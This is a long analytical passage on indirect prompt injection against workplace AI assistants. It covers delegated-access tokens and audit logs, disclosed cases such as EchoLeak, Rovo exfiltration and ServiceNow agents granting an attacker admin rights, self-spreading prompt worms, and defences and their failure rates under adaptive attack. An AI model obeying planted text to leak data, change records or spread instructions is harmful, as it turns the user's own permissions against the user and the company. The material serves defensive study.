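It matters a lot which words the link is attached to. A person who clicks Summarize on an open email already knows that the summary came from the email, but the fake notice still deceives her because she thinks it came from Microsoft. She needs to know that the notice also came from the email. Gemini's output gave similar information when Kev Breen of the security firm Immersive repeated the Gemini attack on July 15, 2025. The warning still appeared, but according to IT Brew, the output began by stating that the email included a hidden warning in its signature. A reader who notices that statement has good reason to doubt that Google wrote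 the warning. Figueroa recommends routinely separating the assistant's own text visually from anything it quotes.

Even a correct link may not help an employee check the assistant's answer. In the ConfusedPilot experiments, one planted document kept Copilot from citing it, and the link to another stopped working after its author deleted the file. When the planted text is hidden, the employee opens the cited email, finds no warning in it, and may conclude that the assistant has information the email doesn't show. A link to the official payments guide won't help her either if a colleague has already copied the contractor's number into it.

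### Whether readers believe the assistant more

The researchers who demonstrated these attacks think they are dangerous because people are less wary of AI assistants than of email. Ahmeti told Underhill's publication that years of learning to distrust suspicious emails do not carry over to AI summaries, and that he was most struck by how much more convincing the planted text became inside the assistant's window. Permiso calls this "trust transfer". Apollo Raines, a software developer whom Arntz quotes, also thinks people have learned to distrust email but not their assistants.

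This is an inference by people who know the attacks well. Permiso's researchers looked at the output and judged that others would find it convincing, but they didn't test it on readers. Barracuda's staged fraud did get past a chief executive and a finance team, but the messages came from real mailboxes and referred to real business, so the result can't show what Copilot's wording added. Kumar and Chopra measured how far models defer to a source that claims to be verified, so their results don't indicate how far employees defer to models.

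A direct test would show the same false notice to one group of employees in the body of an email and to another in an assistant's summary, then count how many in each group followed the link. A third group could get the summary with the notice marked as a quotation from the email. The summary might not lead more people to follow the link. Employees who have caught their assistant in mistakes might trust its summaries less than the emails, and some might find a security alert in a summary odd.

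Part of the danger would remain even if employees trusted a message no more when it came through the assistant. An employee who reads only the summary doesn't see the strange address that might have put her off, and the summary can show her the contents of an email she had already ignored.

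## How the assistant acts under the user's identity

If the assistant can edit the supplier register, the contractor's page may redirect the company's payments even if the employee doesn't believe the new account number. The contractor isn't allowed to change the register, but the employee is, and the assistant acts with her permissions.

### From sign-in to the register's log

When the employee signs in, her company's authorization server issues an access token to the assistant's software. The server controls which programs may use which systems, and the token is a piece of data that those systems accept as proof of permission. According to Microsoft's *Get access on behalf of a user*, the token includes information about whether the program may act for a signed-in user or with its own identity. Acting for a signed-in user is called delegated access.

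The model doesn't need to see the token. It writes a tool call, such as a change to a supplier's record, and the surrounding software sends the call with the token attached. If the call passes through another service on its way to the supplier register, that service exchanges the token for a new one. Microsoft's version of this exchange, the on-behalf-of flow, passes the user's identity and permissions along the chain, so the register can check whether the user may make the change.

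| Step | What the software checks or records | Whose identity it uses |
|---|---|---|
| The employee signs in | Her password and second proof of identity | The employee's |
| The search fetches the wiki page | Her right to open the page | The employee's |
| The model reads the page and writes a tool call | No identity | Nobody's |
| The register receives the call | The token, and her right to edit suppliers | The employee's |
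| The register logs the change | The new account number and the user who changed it | The employee's |

The contractor's name does not appear at the third step. It is in the wiki's edit history, but the tool call contains only a supplier, an account number and an instruction to save. The register's log could look the same as if the employee had typed the number herself.

Every check in the table worked. The on-behalf-of flow prevents the kind of accident Hardy described at Tymshare, where a user damaged a file by using the compiler's permission. Microsoft tells developers never to use a program's own permissions for a call made on behalf of a user, which keeps the user from gaining extra rights through the program. But the contractor wants the employee's rights, and the flow passes those to the register as designed.

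The contractor never has to steal a token, because his page takes effect while the assistant is using a fresh one to answer the employee's question. Tokens often expire quickly, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen one but doesn't help much here.

An investigator can sometimes recover the missing name from other records. Microsoft logs each Copilot interaction with the user's ID, the time and the resources that Copilot accessed. The entry for a resource can include the file's name and location, and a flag that is set if Microsoft detects indirect prompt injection in it, which Microsoft calls a "cross prompt injection attack". The investigator could then find the contractor in the file's edit history.

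But she would start from the register's log, which gives her no reason to suspect the wiki. The flag helps only if a detector recognises the planted text, and a page with just a bank account number contains nothing a detector would recognise. Microsoft also notes that the audit log for agents that companies build in Copilot Studio holds the conversation's identifier but not its text, which a separate security product tries to retrieve.

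### Impersonation and delegation in RFC 8693

The register's log could at least show that a program made the change. Whether it does depends partly on the token. OAuth is a widely used family of standards for giving one program limited access to another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another. It distinguishes two ways for a program A to call a system C on behalf of a user B.

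In the supplier example, A is the assistant, B is the employee and C is the register. With impersonation, A receives B's rights within some limits, and C can't tell A from B. Despite the name, this arrangement is authorised. With delegation, A keeps its own identity, and C can see that A is acting for B.

| Entry in the token | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| The system that should accept it | Supplier register | Supplier register |
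| Subject, the person whose rights apply | The employee | The employee |
| Actor, the program using those rights | Absent | The assistant |
| Scope, the permitted actions | Edit suppliers | Edit suppliers |
| Author of the document behind the request | Absent | Absent |

To get a new token, a program must send the authorization server a token for the user, and it may also send one for itself. If it sends only the user's, delegation is impossible. Even if it sends both, the server decides whether to issue a token that names both the user and the program. Two companies with the same assistant could therefore have different records of what it did.

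Product documentation isn't always a reliable guide to which arrangement a company has. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, for instance, describes AI agents that work for signed-in users through "user delegation" with "agent-specific impersonation". A company can check whether its logs distinguish an employee from her assistant by examining the tokens and log entries.

Delegation has practical advantages. The register could accept changes of address from the assistant but refuse changes of bank account, which it couldn't do if the assistant and the employee looked identical. After a fraud, the company could also list every change made through an assistant. But the contractor would still be missing from the record, because he only wrote some text and never signed in to the register or delegated anything.

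The records become more complicated when the assistant passes a task to another program, such as asking a purchasing agent to update the register. RFC 8693 allows the token to name the purchasing agent as the current actor and the assistant, nested inside that entry, as an earlier one. The standard forbids the register to base its decision on the earlier actor. A register that refuses bank changes from the assistant might therefore accept the same change from the purchasing agent.

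*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard also has no common rules for preserving and validating the chain over several exchanges, and it proposes six ways to do so. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) describes a related problem, that existing standards don't represent actors consistently across different kinds of token. Both are drafts rather than adopted standards. A complete chain would show which programs handled the employee's request and help to trace a fault between them, but it wouldn't include whoever wrote a page that one of them had read.

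### Mail sent as someone and on behalf of someone

Outlook makes this distinction when a human assistant sends email for a manager. Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user* describes two permissions. With Send on Behalf, the recipient sees that the assistant sent the message on behalf of the manager, and the message has separate entries for the actual sender and the person it is from. With Send As, both entries contain the manager's name, and nothing shows that anyone else was involved. A manager can grant Send on Behalf, but only an administrator can grant Send As.

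The same page shows a limit on what planted text can do. When a program using one employee's token tries to send a message from a colleague's address without either permission, the mail service rejects it. So the contractor's page might get the employee's assistant to sign an email with the finance director's name, but the message would still come from the employee's address, unless the employee already had permission to send mail for the director.

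That protection depends on the program using the employee's token. An administrator can instead let a program send mail with its own token, and Microsoft notes that such a program can send as any user in the organisation. If a company gave its assistant this permission, planted text could make it send a message from the director's real address, even if the employee who asked the question had no right to use that address.

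More commonly, an assistant sends a message from the employee's own mailbox with her own token. Neither of the two permissions applies, because the mail service treats the message as her own. The recipient sees only her name. Her Sent Items folder will usually contain a copy, but a program can send a message without saving one, so an empty folder doesn't prove that nothing was sent.

### Disclosed cases

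Research on three commercial products shows what an attacker's text can make an assistant do with a user's rights. In June 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Another security company, AppOmni, tested Now Assist, a set of AI agents in ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle IT support tickets. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* and Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) both concern Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, which works with Atlassian's ticket system, Jira, and its wiki, Confluence.

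In each case the assistant used the rights of the person who was working with it.

| Case | What that person did | What the assistant did with their rights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked Copilot a question after an outsider's email had arrived | Read internal information, which then left the company | Microsoft fixed the flaw |
| Rovo, planted file | Uploaded a file and asked for help with tickets | Read tickets and wiki pages and sent their contents out | No confirmed fix as of August 8, 2026 |
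| Rovo, link | Clicked a link | Read tickets, wiki pages and connected files and sent contents out | Atlassian fixed the flaw on July 8, 2026 |
| ServiceNow | As an administrator, set an agent to work on a ticket | Copied one ticket into another; in other tests, sent emails and assigned roles | ServiceNow called the behaviour intended and updated its documentation |

In the first three cases, the assistant used the user's access rights to read data and passed on what it found. Only the ServiceNow tests show an assistant changing a company's records as the user. All four cases are demonstrations by companies that sell security products. They show that the attacks were possible but don't measure how often they would work.

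### Reading with the user's rights

EchoLeak began with an ordinary-looking email from outside the company. The recipient didn't have to open it or click on anything. When she later asked Copilot about a related subject, its search fetched the email along with her own files, and the planted text caused Copilot to put internal information into the web address of an image. Her software requested the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

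The Rovo attack with a planted file worked in a similar way. In PromptArmor's example, a user uploads a guide to managing tickets that contains hidden text, and asks Rovo to organise his Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as it should. It then adds what it found to a web address belonging to the attacker and opens that address without asking for approval, so the contents appear in the attacker's server logs. If the user returns to the chat later, he sees sensible suggestions for his tickets and no trace of the theft.

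Turning off web search for the whole organisation didn't prevent this. PromptArmor, the only source to report this result, found that the setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but left in place the tool that opens web pages, and that nothing checked whether Rovo had composed the address itself. An administrator who had switched off web search could reasonably have assumed that Rovo no longer contacted outside sites.

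PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on May 23, 2026, and published on August 5, after two follow-ups got no further reply. The Hacker News (2026) found no later update as of August 8. It also disputes PromptArmor's description of the attack as "zero-click", since the user has to give Rovo the file and ask for something. The term fits EchoLeak better because an email arrives without any action by the recipient, but the recipient still had to ask Copilot a question. Both requests were ordinary, so telling employees to be careful about what they click would not have helped.

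RovoBlast used a link instead of a planted document. When the victim clicked it, Rovo opened in her browser, where she was already signed in, and ran the attacker's prefilled request. The application presented the attacker's words as the user's, so the attack didn't depend on the model confusing a document with a person. Varonis found no warning, confirmation or label showing that the request came from outside. The companies that planted recommendations in assistants' memories also used prefilled requests, but they wanted publicity rather than private files.

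The Hacker News reports that in one demonstration the researchers extracted a private API key, a code that lets one program use another, from a Confluence page. Other demonstrations involved Jira tickets and, according to SecurityWeek, SharePoint content with personal data. Rovo can connect to more than 50 other platforms, so one employee's rights may extend well beyond Atlassian's own products. Losing the API key is particularly serious because whoever holds it may be able to use the other program without going through Rovo again.

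In all of these attacks, the assistant could access only what the victim could already open, so what an attacker can get depends on who the victim is. An attacker who reaches a new employee's assistant may get little more than training slides, while one who reaches the finance director's may get the payroll.

The impersonation happened in the request to the file stores, which accepted a search as the victim's although an attacker had chosen what to look for. The stores correctly identified her as allowed to read her own files, and the attacker's server accepted requests regardless of who sent them. The attacks also didn't convince anyone that the victim had said something.

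An outsider can exploit the assistant's read access even if no information leaves the company. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the assistant could read the simulated shoppers' private notes and preferences, but the seller couldn't. The planted text contained a general instruction to connect the product to whatever information the assistant had about the user. The assistant then personalized the sales pitch using only information it was allowed to read. The shopper made the final choice, so a record of the purchase would correctly list her as the buyer and show nothing unusual.

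### Changing records as the user

AppOmni's ServiceNow tests come closest to what the contractor wants. The attacker had an account that could create tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. He planted text in the description of his own ticket and waited for someone with more permissions to have an agent work on it.

An administrator then did so, using an agent that read tickets and sorted them into categories. The planted text contained an instruction to copy the contents of another ticket into the attacker's. The agent had no tool for this, but ServiceNow's agents can find each other and share work, so the software passed the task to a second agent that could read and edit records. The second agent copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, which he was allowed to open and read.

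According to AppOmni, unless a company configures them differently, the agents run with the rights of the user who started the interaction, not those of whoever wrote the text. If they had run with the attacker's rights, ServiceNow would have blocked access to the confidential ticket, as it did when he tried to open it directly. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests.

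In other tests, the planted text led an agent to give the attacker's account the administrator role. This is worse than a single unauthorised change because the attacker no longer needs the assistant afterwards. He can sign in under his own name with real administrator rights, and the system will correctly show that an administrator granted them. If a company had connected its ServiceNow system to email, the agents could also send record contents to an outside address.

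These attacks depended on the second agent, which a company might not know was available. By default, ServiceNow put agents that shared a chat channel into one team and let them find each other. An administrator who set up a harmless sorting agent in the same channel as an editing agent had, in effect, given the sorting agent a way to edit records. Chang and colleagues' email experiments had a similar weak point where one model handed work to another.

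The attacks worked only when the agents could use their tools without asking a person first. That depended on settings, so ServiceNow had no flaw to patch. AppOmni's Aaron Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". Customers who never read the revised documentation may still have the same settings.

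The supplier fraud takes only one edit to an account number, so the contractor doesn't have to see a confidential record or become an administrator. But he needs a user who is allowed to make that edit. If the employee in accounts can view the register but not change it, the register will reject the assistant's call, and the contractor will have to wait until someone in treasury asks about the same supplier. His page can stay in the wiki until then, much as the planted ticket stayed in place until an administrator came along.

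### From one assistant to the next

A message that an assistant sends from an employee's account can be a planted document. Suppose Alice's assistant reads an email with planted text and copies that text into her reply to Bob. The text now comes from a colleague's genuine address. A filter that is stricter with outside mail may let it through, and the mail system's records will name Alice as the sender. When Bob's assistant retrieves the message, it works with Bob's permissions, which may cover files that Alice can't open. If it copies the text into another message, the process repeats with the next recipient.

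The phishing campaign that Barracuda found in 2026 had to make an outside email look like internal correspondence. A message sent by Alice's assistant would not need to be disguised this way, because it would already be internal.

The idea of a planted email that spreads itself is almost as old as indirect prompt injection. In 2023, one of Greshake and colleagues' mock applications forwarded a planted email to the user's contacts. In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi studied the process in more detail, using text designed to make a model repeat it in its output. They called the worm Morris II, after the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. They tested it on email assistants they had built on the models of the time. The text could make these assistants send spam or extract personal data while passing the text on to new recipients.

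Whether such text spreads or dies out depends on how many further assistants each affected assistant reaches. A rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

R = n × f × c × s

Here n is the number of people who receive a message, f is the share whose assistants later fetch it, c is the share of those assistants that copy the planted text into a new message, and s is the share of those new messages that are sent. Suppose, as an invented example, that a message goes to 20 people, a fifth of their assistants fetch it, half of those copy the text, and all the new messages are sent. Then R is 20 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 2, so each affected assistant leads to two more and the number grows. If employees review their drafts and stop three quarters of them, s falls to 0.25 and R to 0.5, and the spread soon ends.

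Reviewing drafts can therefore stop a worm without being perfect, as long as it catches the planted text fairly often. But Bhatt and colleagues found that a harmful reply can pass a human check when its contents are disguised. A large mailing list also raises n, so a company could be safe from spread through ordinary replies but still at risk from one message to all staff.

Later work has shown parts of this process with newer software. Chang and colleagues' planted emails got an assistant to write to all of the user's contacts. But the messages contained a link meant for people, and the researchers didn't test whether the recipients' assistants would pass anything on. The ServiceNow agents passed a planted task between them and wrote the result into a ticket, where another agent could have read it. AppOmni used this behavior to copy confidential text but didn't try to make the instructions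 spread.

The "Word worm" that Constantin described is the closest example of self-spreading text in a commercial product. Copilot copied the text from one file into another, and the new file could affect Copilot in turn. To spread it further, an employee had to share the finished document and a colleague had to use it as material for another one. This is an ordinary way to write a report, but it spreads text much more slowly than email does. The published accounts of these experiments don't describe planted text spreading through a real company by itself.

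## How well training, text marking and detection work

Many of the attacks described so far would fail if the model never followed instructions in the pages it fetched. Developers try to achieve this by marking the fetched text, training the model to ignore instructions in it, or screening it with a separate program. Published attack success rates against these defences range from 0% to 100%, and much of the difference comes from how hard the testers tried to break them.

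### Marking untrusted text

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) proposed spotlighting, which marks fetched text so that the model can recognise it. The application alters the text before the model receives it, and the standing instructions describe the change and tell the model not to obey anything in text marked this way. Spotlighting doesn't change the model, so a company can use it with a model it rents.

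| Version | What the model receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | The page with a symbol before it and another after it | An attacker who learns the symbols can copy them |
| Datamarking | The page with a special character in place of each space, as in "The^supplier^has^a^new^account" | It may not suit some material, such as computer code |
| Encoding | The page rewritten in a standard code such as base64, which the model has to decode | Weaker models make mistakes in decoding |

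The Microsoft researchers tested these versions on 1,000 artificial documents, each containing an order to reply with a single keyword. Just telling GPT-3.5 Turbo not to follow orders in the document barely helped, and delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half. For summarising, datamarking cut the rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to 0%. For answering questions about a document, 8.0% of attacks still worked with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. But encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, so Hines and colleagues recommended it only for the strongest models.

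Those models are obsolete, but the technique is still in use. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines spotlighting with Prompt Shields, its screening service. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version Google tried for email, which inserts a marker after every eight characters of the sender, subject and body.

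The two companies explain differently why marking text works. Hines and colleagues wanted to give the model a continuous signal of where the text came from. Google's researchers found that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of a planted order, which made the model less likely to recognise it as an order. They expected the defence to work poorly against attacks in some languages. If Google's explanation is right, a model that resists planted orders in a marked page hasn't necessarily become better at recognising who wrote the text.

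Marking also can't help with a false statement. The markers between the words of the contractor's page correctly identify it as a document, but they don't show whether the account number is genuine. The model can't safely ignore every instruction on a marked page either, because the company's payments policy will be marked too.

### Separate inputs with matching training

Spotlighting relies on a boundary that the model may never have been trained to respect. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) adds that training. The application supplies the instruction and the data separately, and a program puts reserved tokens between them. The program also deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, repeating until none remain, because deleting one copy can join the text on either side into another.

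The researchers then trained two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, on this format. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they added a second instruction to the data, if there was any. They put a fake answer and imitation separators before about half of these added instructions to make the original task look finished. The correct response always ignored the added instruction.

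Before this training, a planted order that copied the genuine separators worked 96% of the time on both models. Afterwards it never worked, and no other handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. The models remained about as useful as before. Attacks that used a program to search for effective wording succeeded more often. One worked 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. Another, which needs access to the model's internal calculations, worked 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

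Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, suggested a reason for this weakness. StruQ's training rewards the correct answer but never shows the model which answer to avoid. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is:

loss = −ln(probability of the correct answer)

SecAlign trains on pairs of answers, one to the user's instruction and one to the planted order. It uses preference optimisation, which increases the margin between them:

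margin = ln(new ÷ old probability of the correct answer) − ln(new ÷ old probability of the hijacked answer)

Suppose a model starts with a 10% chance of giving the correct answer and a 40% chance of giving the hijacked one. The table compares two possible results of training, using these invented figures.

| | Correct answer | Hijacked answer | StruQ's loss | SecAlign's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
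| Before training | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Only the correct answer changes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| Both answers change | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 3.69 |

StruQ's loss is the same in the last two rows, although the model in the middle row is still as likely to obey the attacker as it was at the start. SecAlign's margin is larger in the last row than in the middle one. In SecAlign's tests, handwritten attacks never worked, and optimised ones mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time.

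*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) varies where the planted order appears in the data and uses the original model's own answers as the examples to prefer or avoid. Both changes are meant to keep the model from learning anything besides the security rule. If planted orders always came last, for instance, the model could learn to ignore the ends of documents.

StruQ and SecAlign train models to distinguish only instructions from data, while the instruction hierarchy uses similar training for conflicts between several ranks. All three methods can produce shortcuts like those Edelman and colleagues found. StruQ also has no examples that train a model to doubt a false approval.

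### Screening retrieved text

A screening classifier scores how closely a passage resembles a prompt injection. If the score is above a threshold, the application removes the passage or stops the request. Most classifiers are small language models trained on ordinary text and known attacks. They are easy to add because the main model doesn't have to change.

A classifier's threshold is hard to set because planted documents are rare. Suppose an assistant reads 100,000 passages a day, of which ten are planted, and the classifier catches 90% of planted passages while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It will flag nine planted passages and about 1,000 genuine ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged passages will be planted. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more planted text through.

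Office documents make this worse because many genuine ones contain instructions. Detectors can also miss planted text that contains no instructions, such as the false labels that one of Zhu's detectors almost always missed.

Other detectors check the assistant's actions. MELON, for example, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as a request for a summary. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the fetched text probably caused it. This could catch a planted instruction that a classifier would miss, but the second run takes extra computation.

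### What happened when attackers adapted

Most of these defences did well in their inventors' tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that those tests were too easy, because they mostly reused fixed collections of known attacks or ran search programs not adjusted to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences with attackers who could see the result of each attempt and adjust the next. Some attackers were programs, and others were people from an online competition with more than 500 participants.

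Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. Some of the 12 protect against jailbreaks, whereas the table covers defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | Method | Attack success rate after attackers adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Separate inputs and training | 100% of the cases tested |
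| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screening | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screening | 71% |
| MELON | Comparing two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

A fixed set of attacks from AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested different defences on different tasks.

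The attackers also had plenty of computing power and could see a screening classifier's score when they attacked it, advantages a criminal would usually lack. Nasr and colleagues still think such classifiers are worth using against unsophisticated attackers, but adding more of them didn't solve the problem. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants between them succeeded in all.

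An outsider who emails a company may get no feedback, but the contractor may have access to the same assistant as the employee. He could ask it how to pay the supplier, read the answer, and edit his page.

### Current figures from developers

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests. The table gives the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

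| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attacker | Attempts | No added safeguards | Added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | Fixed set of 1,130 attacks | 1 | 0.2% | Not tested |
| The same benchmark | The same attacks | 15 | 2.0% | Not tested |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Program that had adapted to earlier models | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
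| Operating a computer's screen, 14 scenarios | Program that had adapted to these scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Web browsing, 129 scenarios | Professional testers | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | 0% |

The benchmark comes from the security firm Gray Swan and builds on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Their co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Gray Swan kept attacks that worked on many models, so they are strong, but the set is fixed, so nobody could adapt the attacks to Opus 5.

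Models have improved quickly on these tests. Anthropic's previous Opus model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed 7.03% of coding attempts and 31.5% of browsing attempts under the same conditions. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on the older Opus 4.6, tested as an agent operating a screen, succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the rate rose to 78.6% with 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. But strong models don't always resist attacks well. Claude Mythos 5 failed 29.7% of browsing attempts without safeguards, while Claude Sonnet 5 failed 0.93%.

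Anthropic also ran other companies' models through the Gray Swan benchmark. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9% for Sol, Terra and Luna, the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI's own tests ranked the three in the opposite order, with Luna the most resistant. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an average of 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The two companies' tests used different attacks and tasks, and OpenAI's figures are for single attempts.

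TechRepublic also reports a rate of about 0.05% for Sol under direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. That figure doesn't apply to planted documents. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. For GPT-5.5, by contrast, VentureBeat reports that OpenAI had published only a test of known attacks on connectors, which link an assistant to services such as email.

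The 0% for browsing applies only with auto mode, a condition missing from The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Auto mode combines what Anthropic calls prompt injection probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. These probes check tool results for planted instructions, whereas the role probes described earlier check for text that the model takes for another speaker's. A company that builds its own assistant on Opus 5 may not have the same protection.

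Even for auto mode, the 0% result comes from a limited sample of 1,290 attempts. If the true rate were 0.23% and the attempts were independent, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no successes. If all ten attempts in a scenario tend to fail together, there are effectively only 129 separate tests, and the same calculation allows a rate of 2.3%. OpenAI similarly warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

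Developers now test some defences much harder than spotlighting or StruQ were first tested, but the published tests of Opus 5 are still milder in some respects than those of Nasr and colleagues. The coding attacker had practised on earlier models, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the browsing testers could adjust their attacks to auto mode. A bug bounty, in which outsiders would attack Opus 5 directly for rewards, was still in preparation when Anthropic published the card. But Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know the system they attack and risk detection with each attempt.

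### Why a low rate can still matter

PYMNTS reports a 1% attack success rate from Anthropic's tests of an earlier system and describes it as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem. A planted page can stay in a wiki for months, and each time an assistant fetches it, the attacker gets another chance. If each exposure succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k exposures is:

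1 − (1 − p)^k

If each exposure succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k exposures fail is (1 − p)^k. With p at 1% and k at 200, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, and on average two exposures would succeed. With p at 0.2%, the chance of at least one success in 200 exposures would be about 33%.

The formula often overestimates test results, as this comparison shows. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

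| Model and test | Rate for one attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a screen | 0.54% | 200 | 66% of scenarios | 7% of scenarios |

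The last row shows the reason most clearly. Of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 across 14 scenarios, about 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. The attack success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the average of 0.54% doesn't describe any of them. If a company's assistant does work like that in the vulnerable scenario, an attacker with ten attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

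Exposures to a single wiki page are probably even less independent. The employees use the same assistant, ask similar questions and receive the same planted paragraph, so the text may fail with all of them or work with dozens before anyone notices. The average could still be two successes in 200, but many companies would have none and a few would have a large number.

Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure will have a better chance on the next attempt, so a rate measured on first attempts would be too low. A company that finds and deletes the page after ten exposures lowers the attacker's overall chance by limiting k to ten.

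The same assumption matters when a company combines safeguards. If a screening program misses one attack in ten, and a check on tool calls independently misses one in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both. Anthropic designed auto mode so that an attack has to get past its two layers separately. But neither layer is likely to act if the page contains only a bank account number and the employee herself asks the assistant to update the supplier's record.

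### Obedience and impersonation in these tests

Anthropic describes a successful injection as one that makes the model follow a planted instruction "as if it had come from the user". But its tests measure only whether the attack achieved its harmful result, not whether the model mistook the text for the user's words. The keyword test by Hines and colleagues and most results in this section have the same limitation.

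StruQ's experiments come closer to measuring impersonation. A plain planted order worked 6% of the time on the Llama model without the defence. The success rate rose to 96% when a fake answer and copied separators were placed before the order. The order was to print a certain word in both cases, so most of the increase must come from the false signs that a new request had begun. Nasr and colleagues found that most of their automated attacks on StruQ imitated system messages, but they don't report how well the same orders would have worked without the imitation.

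The difference between obedience and impersonation helps explain why the same model's results can differ so much. Only 0.2% of single attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, which tries to induce harmful acts such as destroying data or sending it to outsiders. But the model followed nearly all the everyday requests that Edelman and colleagues disguised as a user's message. A model can refuse to destroy files no matter who seems to be asking, but a request to change a supplier's bank details can be routine when it comes from someone who works in accounts.

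None of the developers' tests described here checks for false attributions in answers. An assistant that ignored every order on the contractor's page but reported the director's false approval as fact would pass them all. To test for this, a company could plant harmless false approvals in a copy of its wiki, ask the assistant ordinary questions, and count how often it repeats an approval without saying where it came from.

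## Limits on what retrieved text can make the system do

Even a model that does well in such tests may sometimes follow instructions in a planted page, so a company also needs limits that don't depend on the model. For example, the program that passes the model's tool calls to the supplier register can block some of them. Microsoft's rule of thumb for developers designing such limits is that an attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent do anything a user can prompt it to do.

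The employee's access rights don't limit what planted text can make the assistant do, because those are the rights the contractor wants to use. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorised. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose the stricter principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful effects. A trained model can only make such an action less likely, but ordinary software can apply the same test to every tool call, however persuasive the planted text is.

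### Read-only modes, fixed recipients and the Rule of Two

The simplest limit is to take tools away. A read-only assistant can't change the register, and one that can email only a fixed list of recipients can't write to a stranger. The software can also block outgoing email whenever the model's input contains text from outside the company.

These limits need to cover more than the obvious tools. EchoLeak got information out of Copilot through the web address of an image, without the assistant sending a message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against treating mail to colleagues as safe. Allowing mail only within the company stops data from leaving by email, but the assistant could still ask a coworker to approve something dangerous. The restriction would not stop the contractor, who only needs the assistant to send treasury a false request.

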